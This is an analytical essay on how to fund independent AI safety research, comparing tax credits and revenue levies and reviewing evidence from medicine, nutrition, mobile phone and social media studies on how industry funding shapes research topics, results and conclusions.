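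The wording allows two readings with very different costs. If a developer raised its qualifying research from $100 million to $140 million, the credit could apply to the increase or to the whole amount:

- Increase only: 25% × $40 million = $10 million
- Whole amount: 25% × $140 million = $35 million

The increase-only version is better value for the public, since most of the $100 million would probably have gone to research anyway. Under either version, a developer that makes a loss might owe no income tax, so the credit could be worthless to it unless the government paid it out in cash or let the developer use it in a later year.

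The company would keep nearly all the control points. It would choose the topics and the researchers, and it could do all the work in-house. The eight eligible areas include alignment, protection against attacks, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI, so a developer could claim the credit for research that mainly improves its product. It would have little reason to investigate whether to delay that product. One advantage of the credit over a levy is that a company's own staff can already study its unreleased models. The publication rule would also make public some work that now stays private. A government could sensibly adopt the credit alongside a levy, but the credit would not replace one.

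### An invented levy in good and bad years

Consider a levy of 0.2% on developers' AI revenue from the previous year. Unlike the 0.05% contribution that Koivula and Tlaie proposed, it is compulsory. In a good year the companies have $100 billion of AI revenue, and in a bad year they have $60 billion:

- Good year: 0.2% × $100 billion = $200 million
- Bad year: 0.2% × $60 billion = $120 million

If the fund spent whatever came in, a bad year would force it to cut grants by 40%. It could instead give $160 million every year, saving $40 million in each good year and drawing $40 million from its reserve in each bad one. To get through two bad years in a row, it would need a reserve of $80 million, which would take two good years to build up. If the charge were based on the previous year's revenue, as the gambling levy is, the fund would also have several months' warning of a fall in income.

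A larger reserve could protect researchers against repeal. If each year's $160 million went to three-year grants that the fund paid in equal parts, it would end every year still owing two-thirds of the newest grants and one-third of the previous year's:

- $107 million + $53 million = $160 million

If the fund held that sum in reserve, a hostile government could stop future grants but would have no excuse for leaving current ones unpaid. The fund should keep the reserve in stable assets such as government bonds, because AI shares would probably fall in the same years as income from the levy.

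An AI levy needs a larger reserve than a gambling levy because AI revenue could double in a year or collapse. Britain's gambling market grew 4.4% to £17.46 billion in the latest financial year (Dawson, *Britain's gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*, 2026). If AI revenue doubled to $200 billion, the levy would raise $400 million, and a fund that rushed to spend it would have to accept much weaker proposals. The law could cap the reserve and automatically lower the levy rate once the fund reached the cap. Recipients may also want their own savings. GamCare, a British charity that treats gamblers, saved £16 million, nearly ten months of its income, for the change to levy funding (SBC News, *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition*, 2026).

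A levy fund still has a small financial interest in the industry's growth. A research finding that cut AI revenue by 1% would cost this fund $2 million in a good year. The OpenAI Foundation would lose about $2 billion if OpenAI's value fell by 1%.

The definition of AI revenue would cause more arguments than the rate, since Google, for example, could count money earned from AI-assisted searches as advertising income. Sanders's bill deals with this by forcing companies to split off their AI businesses, which is far too drastic for a 0.2% charge. A levy could start with subscriptions and paid access to models, even though it would miss some other AI revenue.

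### Objections to a levy

Political interference is the most serious danger. A minister who wants the AI industry to grow, as the British ministers responsible for the Alignment Project do, may prefer research that reassures customers. Governments also use AI themselves, and may not welcome research into how well it works in, for example, welfare offices. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has criticised a proposed 2026 US rule that would give agencies more grounds for ending federal grants, pointing out that universities hire staff and enrol students around multi-year funding. Levy money distributed through ordinary federal grants would face the same risk.

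Legislators can reduce the risk by writing the research share into the law and keeping ministers away from individual awards. Parts of both senators' proposals would help. Kelly's fund would spend without waiting for Congress to approve a budget each year. Sanders's commissioners would serve five-year terms, could own no shares in the companies concerned, and could lose their posts only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. A later Congress could repeal all of this, but only by passing a new law, whereas a private donor can simply stop giving.

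Companies may also pass the cost on to their customers. When Britain raised its duty on online casino games from 21% to 40% in April 2026, the government's budget forecaster expected operators to recover most of the extra cost through lower payouts and smaller bonuses, according to London Loves Business' *Britain's 40% online casino tax* (2026). AI developers would probably do something similar, but even if they passed on the entire 0.2% levy, a customer who pays $20 a month would pay only four cents more.

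This reply works only if the rate stays low. The Netherlands raised its gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in 2025 and expected another €108 million, but receipts rose by only €2 million, partly because new limits on players' deposits shrank the market. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* warns that an industry-specific tax could grow too large and take money away from companies' own research. It also cites an American precedent, the Universal Service Fund, which requires telephone companies to help pay for service in rural areas.

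An exemption for small companies would deal with most of what some people fear about a levy, which is that it would entrench the largest developers because they can absorb a new charge and the paperwork more easily than a start-up can. New York's $500 million threshold is a reasonable model. But if a 0.2% levy applied to all the revenue of any company above that threshold, a company with $499 million in revenue would owe nothing and one with $501 million would owe about $1 million. The law should charge only the revenue above the threshold, so that the second company would owe $2,000. Large developers might claim that paying most of the levy entitles them to seats on the fund's board, but the law should deny them those seats, as Britain did with the gambling industry.

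The British record gives more support to the complaint that grant-making is slow. The levy began in April 2025, and UKRI (2025) scheduled the national research centre to start on 27 April 2026. UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants*, an £18 million open call, closes on 8 December 2026, so the researchers it funds are unlikely to start before 2027. An AI safety project that waited as long might study a model that was no longer in use. The call also requires a university or another eligible British research organisation to lead each project, although charities and businesses can be co-leads. Under a similar rule for AI, many of the nonprofits that do the most relevant work would have to find such a partner before they could apply.

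Much of the delay came from building a new programme, which happens only once. UKRI also commissioned its short evidence reviews while it was still setting up the centre. A government that needed to move quickly could give the first year's money to several existing grant-makers with no ties to developers, and let each make small awards within weeks. With 10% of the hypothetical levy's $160 million a year, they could make 80 grants of $200,000 while the new body was still hiring staff.

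## Models of how a funder shapes research

A levy determines who pays for research, but someone still has to decide what researchers work on and which of them get the money. Economists and philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of both decisions. The models leave out most of what happens in a real fund, but they help explain when a funder's control is useful and how it can distort a field even if everyone is honest.

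### Freedom or direction

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, asked why scientists choose their own methods in universities while managers choose for them in companies. Economists usually justify university research by pointing out that companies underinvest in ideas their rivals can copy. The paper sets that aside and considers only control. Scientists will accept lower pay in return for freedom, but they may then spend their time on something of no use to whoever is paying. The model has four quantities:

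- *V* is the value of success.
- *p* is the probability that a scientist succeeds if she follows the funder's preferred line of research.
- *α* is the chance that a free scientist would choose that line anyway.
- *z* is the payment that would make up for having to follow a line she likes less.

Neither side knows at the time of hiring which line of research the scientist will prefer, because that depends on details she learns only after she starts. A company will order her onto its own preferred line whatever she prefers, and with probability 1 − *α* this will be against her wishes. She therefore asks for extra pay of (1 − *α*)*z* in advance.

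A directed scientist produces an expected value of *pV*, and a free one produces *αpV*. Freedom costs the funder the difference, (1 − *α*)*pV*, but saves the extra pay. It is the better choice when:

- (1 − *α*)*z* > (1 − *α*)*pV*, which simplifies to *z* > *pV*

Suppose a fund is hiring a team that has a 50% chance of success and would choose the fund's preferred line of research 70% of the time. Directing the team costs an extra $1 million in pay, so *z* is about $3.3 million.

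| | Success worth $10 million | Success worth $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, directed team | $5 million | $2 million |
| Expected value, free team | $3.5 million | $1.4 million |
| Loss from freedom | $1.5 million | $0.6 million |
| Extra pay for direction | $1 million | $1 million |
| Better choice | direction, by $0.5 million | freedom, by $0.4 million |

The two choices are equally good when success is worth about $6.7 million.

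### Early and late stages

Most research takes several steps, and the value of an early step depends on what it makes possible later. Suppose the $10 million is the reward for completing the last step. The fund directs that step, expects $5 million and pays the extra $1 million, which leaves $4 million before the team's basic pay. Completing the previous step is therefore worth $4 million, and at that value it is better to leave the team free. Success one step earlier is worth only $1.4 million. A directed team would produce $0.7 million for $1 million in extra pay, so a company would not attempt the work, but a free team would still be worth having.

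Aghion and colleagues prove that, in their model, there is never an advantage in directing the early steps of research and leaving the later ones free, even if some steps are much harder than others.

A company could promise its scientists freedom, as 3M and Google have done by letting certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. But its managers would gain from breaking the promise once the scientists were at work, and the model predicts that they will interfere more as a product gets closer to market. University administrators can keep the promise more easily because they don't earn more when a project makes money. A separate fund can make a similar commitment with multi-year grants that neither it nor its donors can redirect.

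A company that takes control too early can also reduce the chance of success. In one of the paper's examples, a product needs eight steps. If scientists work freely for the first three, the chance of reaching the product is 7.8%. If a company takes over after the first, the chance falls to 4.4%, partly because the company must pay more per scientist and so hires only about two for the second step. The example exaggerates the difference, since it assumes that scientists who work freely cost nothing.

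A free team that wanders off might start a new line of research, but the model so far assumes it produces nothing. Under that assumption, directing the team was worth $0.5 million more than leaving it free in the $10 million case. If a team that wanders off has a 20% chance of starting a line worth $10 million, the value of leaving it free rises by $0.6 million (a 30% chance of wandering off × 20% × $10 million), which makes freedom the better choice. Much of AI safety began with people working on questions that no company was studying.

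### A funder with different aims

The paper assumes that success is worth the same to the funder as to society, which may not be true when the funder is an AI developer. Suppose better monitoring software is worth $10 million to a developer but $4 million to the public. A free team would work on the software 70% of the time and otherwise study how criminals use the developer's product for fraud, which is worth $10 million to the public and nothing to the developer. Both projects have a 50% chance of success.

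The developer will direct the team, as in the first column of the table. The results for the public are:

- Directed: 0.5 × $4 million − $1 million in extra pay = $1 million
- Free: (0.7 × 0.5 × $4 million) + (0.3 × 0.5 × $10 million) = $2.9 million

If the fraud study would also cost the developer $10 million in lost sales, a free team would be worth only $2 million to it instead of $3.5 million. The developer would then pay up to $3 million extra for control, twice as much as before. It would pay the most to direct research when its interests differed most from the public's.

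Corporate AI research tends to favour work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, over problems that appear in use, such as bias, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is some evidence that funders shape what gets studied, but companies may also concentrate on unreleased models because only they can study them freely.

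The model supports directing some research, but it does not show that a developer should direct it. A separate fund can also commission a narrowly specified study, and the fund's idea of a valuable result may be closer to the public's.

### Choosing among honest researchers

A funder can also bias a field through its choice of grantees, without interfering in anyone's research. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats.

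Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so some cardiologists in the 1970s thought drugs to suppress them would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether a drug steadied the heartbeat, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick method. When one of these researchers found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

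Morganroth held his views before he worked with the companies, and he kept them. Company money let researchers like him publish a great deal, and they went on to write textbooks, organise conferences and advise the US drug regulator. Even researchers without company funding adopted the quick method. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed at least tens of thousands of people. Many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in that trial, which suggests they were honest.

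Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which money could not affect anyone's judgement, to rule out the objection that funding sways researchers unconsciously. Twenty researchers compare two treatments, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 45%. In each round, every researcher tests the treatment she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and her colleagues'. Their methods differ, and some methods make the worse treatment look better. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone already in the field, most often someone who runs many trials.

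In one model, a company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favour its product, which is the worse treatment. Even modest payments make the field less likely to settle on the better treatment. The company can do this only because researchers use different methods, which lets it choose whom to fund.

The simulation also tested an independent funding agency as a remedy. The agency made the bias worse if it funded the most productive researchers, because company money had helped the company's favoured researchers become productive. It did much better if it ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity.

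Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that a real company can't know in advance which scientists' methods will suit it. In their simulation, the company starts out ignorant and learns from each round's results which of 100 scientists to fund again. It still disrupted the field's consensus, and when methods varied widely, it could lead most scientists to the wrong conclusion. The simulation may overstate this effect because scientists without funding contribute no evidence, so when the company is the only funder, the field sees only the results it has paid for.

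### Twenty laboratories

In an invented example of selection by a funder, ten laboratories have experts attack an AI model for weeks, and 60% of their studies find a serious fault. Another ten use a quick automated test, and 20% of their studies find one. Each laboratory completes one study a year. A developer then gives the quick laboratories enough money to double their output. Later, five of the slow laboratories switch to the quick method and get the same support.

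| Situation | Slow studies | Quick studies | Studies that find faults | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No developer money | 10 | 10 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 40% |
| Quick laboratories double their output | 10 | 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 33% |
| Five slow laboratories also switch | 5 | 30 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 26% |

Nobody has faked or hidden a result, and more studies find faults at the end than at the start. A specialist who knows which method each study used would not be misled, but a minister who hears that about three-quarters of studies found no serious fault might conclude that the models had become safer, even though they had not changed.

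We can't tell from the table which method is right. If the experts often raise false alarms, the move to quick tests might be an improvement. The problem is that the developer's preferences changed the balance of evidence although nobody had checked which method was more accurate.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that a funder can select questions as well as methods. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses accurate, often high-quality research that still misleads people on important matters. For example, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that Coca-Cola has funded research on the link between inactivity and obesity. An AI developer could similarly fund excellent studies of how careless users cause accidents, but none of how its product's design contributes to them.

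### Why a right to publish is not enough

Written rights to publish served researchers well at the Health Effects Institute and in BP's Gulf of Mexico programme, but they do not prevent selection. In the invented example, even if all 35 of the final year's studies appeared in full, the share that found faults would still be 26%, because publication rights cannot apply to the slow studies that the laboratories never carried out.

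Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a real case in which a company's control of data limits what a guarantee of publication can achieve. Meta is giving four laboratories data about teenagers' use of its platform, and journals agree to publish the results whatever they show. But the laboratories are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw was related to eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside studies can't detect harm from particular kinds of posts, so guaranteeing their publication offers little reassurance about such harm.

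More funders may help, depending on how they choose. Suppose the developer has doubled the quick laboratories' output, so that 33% of studies find faults, and another funder then pays for ten more studies:

- It rewards the laboratories with the most publications, so all ten use the quick method: 12 of 40 studies find faults, or 30%.
- It divides the studies equally between the two groups: 14 of 40, or 35%.
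- It is an insurer that pays for AI accidents and wants faults found, so all ten use the slow method: 16 of 40, or 40%.

A lottery would on average give the same result as equal division. In the simulation by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, adding a funder that chose at random made it harder for the company to mislead the field. Most proposed lotteries would first remove weak applications, so a fund would not have to support bad science.

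The insurer offsets the developer because it wants something different. Adding more developers that liked the quick test would only push the share lower. But the insurer has only restored the original balance, and it has its own reasons to prefer one answer. Someone also needs to pay for a direct comparison of the methods, like the 1989 heart trial, which checked whether patients lived longer. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) recommends that public funders deliberately support different approaches and have important findings independently assessed.

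Regulators could instead require everyone to use the same method. Beyermann, in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that the rules for bringing drugs to market limit industry's influence by reducing the variety of methods. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could have a similar effect on AI testing. But if three developers control the standard, they could choose a convenient method for the whole field.

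### Where each kind of research belongs

By Aghion and colleagues' reasoning, a developer should direct work to fix a known fault in a model it is about to release. The work is nearly finished, the developer and its customers both want it to succeed, and a team that turned to other questions would waste valuable time. Alignment theory, which may be many steps from any use, belongs with researchers who choose their own approach. The Alignment Project's grants to economists and physicists fit this reasoning better than the AI Safety Fund's rule that projects must concern the newest models.

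Holman and Bruner give a reason to keep developers from choosing grantees whenever honest researchers disagree about methods and the answer affects the developers' income. That reason applies to testing whether a fix to a developer's model works. Such testing is also late-stage work that needs close direction, so a separate fund should specify the test and choose the laboratory. The developer can supply the model and explain how the fix is meant to work.

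### Assumptions that may fail for AI safety

The case for freedom depends on scientists accepting lower pay for it. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared job offers to the same biologists and found that firms that let scientists publish offered about 25% less. This trade-off may not hold in AI. Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes AI research shifting from universities toward large technology firms, which offer computing power and unreleased models as well as high salaries. A researcher who wants to study the newest systems may feel freer inside a developer than outside it. In that case *z* is small, and a fund saves little by offering freedom.

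The model also assumes that free and directed scientists have the same chance of success on the preferred line. Without access to an unreleased AI model, an outside team might have a 20% chance instead of 50%. If success is worth $4 million, the outside team's expected result would fall from $1.4 million to $0.56 million. A directed team's would be $1 million after the extra pay, so direction would be the better choice. Giving outsiders access to the AI model would make freedom the better choice again. *Of Mice and Academics*, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues, found a similar benefit from openness in mouse genetics, where strong restrictions on research tools had led to less exploration and less varied research.

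The argument about early and late stages assumes that a funder can tell them apart, but nobody knows how many steps remain before people can reliably control AI systems far more capable than themselves. The argument also assumes that free scientists tend to leave the funder's preferred line together. If their tastes were completely independent, a fund with 100 free scientists could count on about 70 to follow that line, and at every stage the choice would depend only on which arrangement had the lower wage bill. A large fund with varied grantees may be closer to this case than a small one.

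Industrial selection may be weaker in AI safety than in the heart-drug case because developers sometimes want faults found, especially faults that would embarrass them after release. Accidents can also correct a biased field. People learned something about OpenAI's agents from the Hugging Face break-in that did not depend on any researcher's choice of test. And AI models change so quickly that a method may lose its influence before a generation of students has copied it.

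Other features of the field make selection easier. It is small, so one donor can change the balance of methods with a few grants. It also has no agreed way to measure safety, so methods vary widely. The simulation's link between money and influence is plausible for AI too, since *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) finds that other researchers cite papers funded by big technology companies more often. Access to unreleased models can have the same effect as money. Laboratories that a developer chooses for access could publish results that no rival can match, and newcomers would have good reason to learn their methods.

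## Evidence on what independence changes

A funder can affect which questions researchers ask, what results they get and how they interpret those results. For example, a developer that pays for research on an AI tutor for schools might fund studies of how fast pupils learn but none of whether they come to depend on the tutor. It might compare the tutor with no help instead of with a human teacher, which makes a good result more likely. Or its researchers might describe a small gain as a large one.

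Most of the evidence on results and interpretation comes from medicine and other older fields. Studies of AI have mainly counted topics and citations.

### Which questions researchers ask

Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, reviewed 36 studies from several fields. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and found that companies tend to favour research on products and activities that can be sold. Seven drew on internal company documents, which showed that industries reshaped whole fields by prioritising topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, most of whom knew that a sponsor could influence their priorities.

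The 19 comparisons each describe a single point in time, so they can't show that money changed anyone's topic. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes one in which 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food. The documents are better evidence of intent, but companies whose files become public are probably not typical. There is less agreement about whether industry's preferences spread through universities. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier studies reached opposite answers and that most relied on interviews or case studies, even though researchers may not notice what has shaped their own agendas.

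*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research at six American universities. It draws on 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers used one of OpenAI's models to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies' most influential work was on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while the universities paid more attention to ethics and bias. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

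Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that appear once people use a product. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives these rates:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
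| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, but by this measure universities neglect them almost as much. Companies publish about as often as universities on persuasion, audits and copyright, which could all embarrass them, though the counts are tiny (two company papers on copyright). They publish twice as often as universities on accuracy, where customers notice faults. Universities lead on medicine, perhaps because many have medical schools. The gap on misinformation is the table's best evidence that companies avoid an awkward subject.

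The study's main weakness as evidence about funds is that it compares employers rather than funders, so a Stanford professor with a Google grant counts as a university author. It also covers only published work, and Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was keeping results from competitors. Its keyword searches miss papers that use other terms. The dataset lacks one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, while the OpenAI papers it includes have fewer than 18,000 in total. Three foundations funded the study, and one of them, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, also gives to the AI Safety Fund.

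Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken money from them or written papers with their staff. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had a recent tie to one of these companies.

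That figure sounds more alarming than the 21% of authors who had ties. If each author independently had a 21% chance of a tie, a four-author paper would have a 61% chance of including at least one author with a tie (1 − 0.79⁴).

The study's comparison between subjects is more useful. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of platforms and networks. This fits the worry that companies prefer research on users' choices to research on their own products. But ties were about as common in mental health research as in the whole sample, even though few subjects could do Meta more damage. The study sorted papers only by broad subject, so it can't show whether researchers with ties asked gentler questions about mental health than others did.

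*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* comes closest to measuring funding itself, because it uses the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. In papers with company money, 77% of citations went to ten fields, compared with 75% in papers with only public or nonprofit money and 72% in papers with no declared funding. Company money was therefore associated with slightly narrower research. The data end in 2022, before most of today's AI safety funds existed.

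### Who gets noticed and who reviews

Company funding may have more influence on which research people read. In the same conference data, for 2018 to 2022, the median paper with company funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for public or nonprofit funding and 10 for none. Companies may instead have picked better projects, or paid for software and datasets that other researchers then had to cite. The link across individual papers is also weak. The study reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, which accounts for about 2% of the variation (the square of the correlation), not the 13.3% the study reports.

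The "insularity" in the title is also weak. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than other papers cited them. This tendency to cite within the group was stronger among papers with public or nonprofit funding and among those with no funding.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media papers with company ties got about twice the attention of other papers, counting citations, news stories and policy documents. Of the 80 academic editors they examined, 34% had a company tie, and editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. None of those papers disclosed the editor's tie. Of 82 publicly named reviewers, 30% had recent ties. They estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who allowed their names to appear.

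A separate fund could have the same problem if most of the experts who score its proposals have ties to developers, even if its board has none. Asking these experts to declare their interests would help only if they did so. Of the 227 social media papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. Public records also miss many ties. When the team checked editors' CVs, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in published declarations or lists of awards.

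### What results researchers get

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is the best summary of the effect of industry funding on results. This review from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combines 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones would.

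Lundh and colleagues rate this as moderate-quality evidence. They have much less evidence on harms, because only four papers compared how often studies reported favourable results on side effects. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so industry sponsorship could have made such results rarer or almost three times as common. This gap is unfortunate for AI, where safety research is mostly about harms.

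The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Industry-sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients at random and following them up, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, whose author has submitted papers declaring industry ties, argues that each study should be judged on its design because, short of fraud, any corrupting influence should be visible in the protocol and analysis.

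Cochrane's finding can support either side. If reviewers find nothing wrong with the sponsored studies, companies may simply be testing better products, since a drug that reaches a large trial has already passed earlier ones. But a study can follow every rule and still have a design that favors the sponsor's drug. In a 2006 overview, most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A company that never tests its drug against a rival's can get favorable results honestly, so funding may affect results through the choice of question.

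Estimates of the size of the effect also vary. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the maker of the drink had paid for the whole study than when no company had contributed. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an estimate that industry-funded nutrition studies report only 3.2% more positive findings. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. A "positive" finding usually means that the researchers detected an effect, but for a soft drink company studying diabetes, the favourable result would be no effect.

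AI developers are often in the same position as the soft drink company, because they benefit when a safety test finds no problems. Research on mobile phones is a good parallel.

### The mobile phone studies

*Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 59 laboratory experiments that exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation phones emit and measured brain activity, memory, hormones and similar outcomes. The review distinguishes four kinds of funding.

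| | Industry only (12 studies) | Public or charity (11) | Mixed (14) | Not stated (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported at least one significant effect | 33% | 82% | 71% | 77% |
| Authors concluded there was no effect | 83% | 45% | 29% | 23% |
| Title announced no effect | 42% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| Volunteers and assessors both blinded | 8% | 27% | 57% | 14% |

The authors compare the groups by their odds, meaning the number of studies that reported an effect divided by the number that did not:

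- Industry: 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5
- Public or charity: 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5
- Industry compared with public: 0.5 ÷ 4.5 = 0.11

The confidence interval is 0.02 to 0.78, so the true difference could be very large or fairly modest, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Adjusting separately for the number of outcomes, the design or the quality of the studies barely changed the result.

"At least one significant effect" is a crude measure, because a study that tests enough outcomes will probably find an effect by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, a study of 10 unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a study of 17 has a 58% chance. The median industry-funded study reported 17.5 outcomes, and the median publicly funded study reported 10. If phones had no effect, the industry-funded studies should have produced more false alarms, yet they reported fewer effects. Outcomes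 within a study are usually related, which lowers these percentages, but the pattern is still odd. Industry-funded researchers may have left out some results or applied stricter standards, or publicly funded researchers may have searched harder for an effect.

Huss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which group was closer to the truth. If public agencies and charities tend to fund researchers who already worry about radiation, the resulting studies could exaggerate the danger. Similarly, if a separate fund's grantees found more faults in AI models than a developer's grantees did, outsiders would know that the funder mattered, but not which group's studies to believe.

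### How researchers interpret their results

Researchers can draw different conclusions from the same results. In the Cochrane review, industry-sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as others to reach conclusions that favoured the product, a slightly bigger gap than for results. Their conclusions also matched their results only 0.83 times as often. If conclusions and results agreed in 90 of every 100 other studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones. Only six papers measured this agreement, and the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.98, would be a trivial difference.

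A mismatch between a study's results and its conclusion is hard to judge, because dismissing a single odd result among 17 can be good judgement. The phone studies had such mismatches under both industry and public funding. Four of the twelve industry-funded experiments reported a significant effect, but ten concluded that there was none, so at least two must have discounted an effect they had reported. Of the eleven publicly funded experiments, nine reported an effect and five concluded that there was none, so at least three must have discounted theirs.

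Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for AI safety. Bak-Coleman and Strauss and their colleagues studied research topics and influence, not whether researchers with company money reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. A reviewer could take all published tests of a given model, hide the funders' names, and check whether the conclusions follow from the measurements.

### Mixed funding and firewalls

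Many AI safety funds combine money from developers, governments and foundations, so the 14 phone studies with mixed funding are especially relevant. They resemble the publicly funded studies much more than the industry-funded ones. They also had the best methods, which suggests that company money doesn't have to lower quality.

There are too few studies to support a firm conclusion. The odds that a mixed-funding study reported an effect were 0.56 times those for a publicly funded study, with an interval from 0.08 to 3.80. Mixed-funding studies could therefore differ from publicly funded ones as much as industry-funded studies appear to, or they could be more likely than publicly funded studies to report an effect. The results also don't show a clear difference between mixed and industry funding. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives about an 11% chance of a gap at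 least as large as the one observed if the source of funding made no difference.

The evidence for a difference in conclusions is stronger. Four of the 14 mixed-funding studies concluded that there was no effect, compared with ten of the 12 industry-funded studies. By the same test, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. But the table allows several comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a striking gap by chance.

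Huss and colleagues also didn't record whether the mixed-funding studies had firewalls. Those studies might have resembled publicly funded ones because a rule kept the companies out, because a public funder was watching, or because good researchers attract several donors. The drinks research can't show which explanation is right, because Katan's comparison of trials groups mixed funding with no industry funding. None of the 16 trials funded by industry alone reported an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did.

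The Interphone study, an international investigation of whether mobile phones cause tumours, had a firewall between its industry funders and its researchers. Two industry associations gave money to the International Union Against Cancer, which passed it to the researchers. According to *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults*, written agreements guaranteed the scientists' independence, and the terms were public. The associations could see results no more than seven days before publication, and only in confidence.

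But the firewall covered only the money that went through the cancer union. *Mobile phones and head tumours* points out that several of the scientists also received funds from phone companies in their own countries. An AI fund with an excellent firewall could have the same gap if its grantees also took computing credits or consulting fees from the developers they study. To close it, the fund would have to ask grantees about everything they receive from developers.

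Interphone is an example of how to build a firewall, but we can't tell from it whether firewalls work, because nobody ran the same study without one. Graham, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, found 81 studies, published between 2009 and 2023, of policies meant to limit the influence of drug and device companies. Most dealt only with disclosure by authors, which did not appear to reduce bias much. There was little or no research on other safeguards. It is plausible that mixed money behind a firewall behaves like public money, and the Health Effects Institute is one impressive case in support, but nobody has measured this well.

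### Other explanations for the differences

Companies may choose researchers who already differ from their peers, rather than change the researchers they support. The social media study fits this explanation. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all company support, measured in years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie to a company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies seek out prominent scientists or help to make them prominent.

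In the simulations of industrial selection, a company biased the field by choosing which researchers to fund, even though the money changed nobody's mind. Whether funding changes researchers' views or only selects among researchers therefore matters less than it first appears when deciding who should hold a fund.

Companies' exclusive access to data and models may help explain why their AI papers concentrate on new models, but it explains the social media pattern less well. Company ties were most common in research on misinformation, where many experiments need no inside access because they just ask volunteers whether they would share a false headline. Research on how platforms work would benefit far more from company data, but had few ties. This may be because researchers could for years study Twitter, now X, using data the company made widely available, without working with its staff. Only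 1% of authors had a tie to X.

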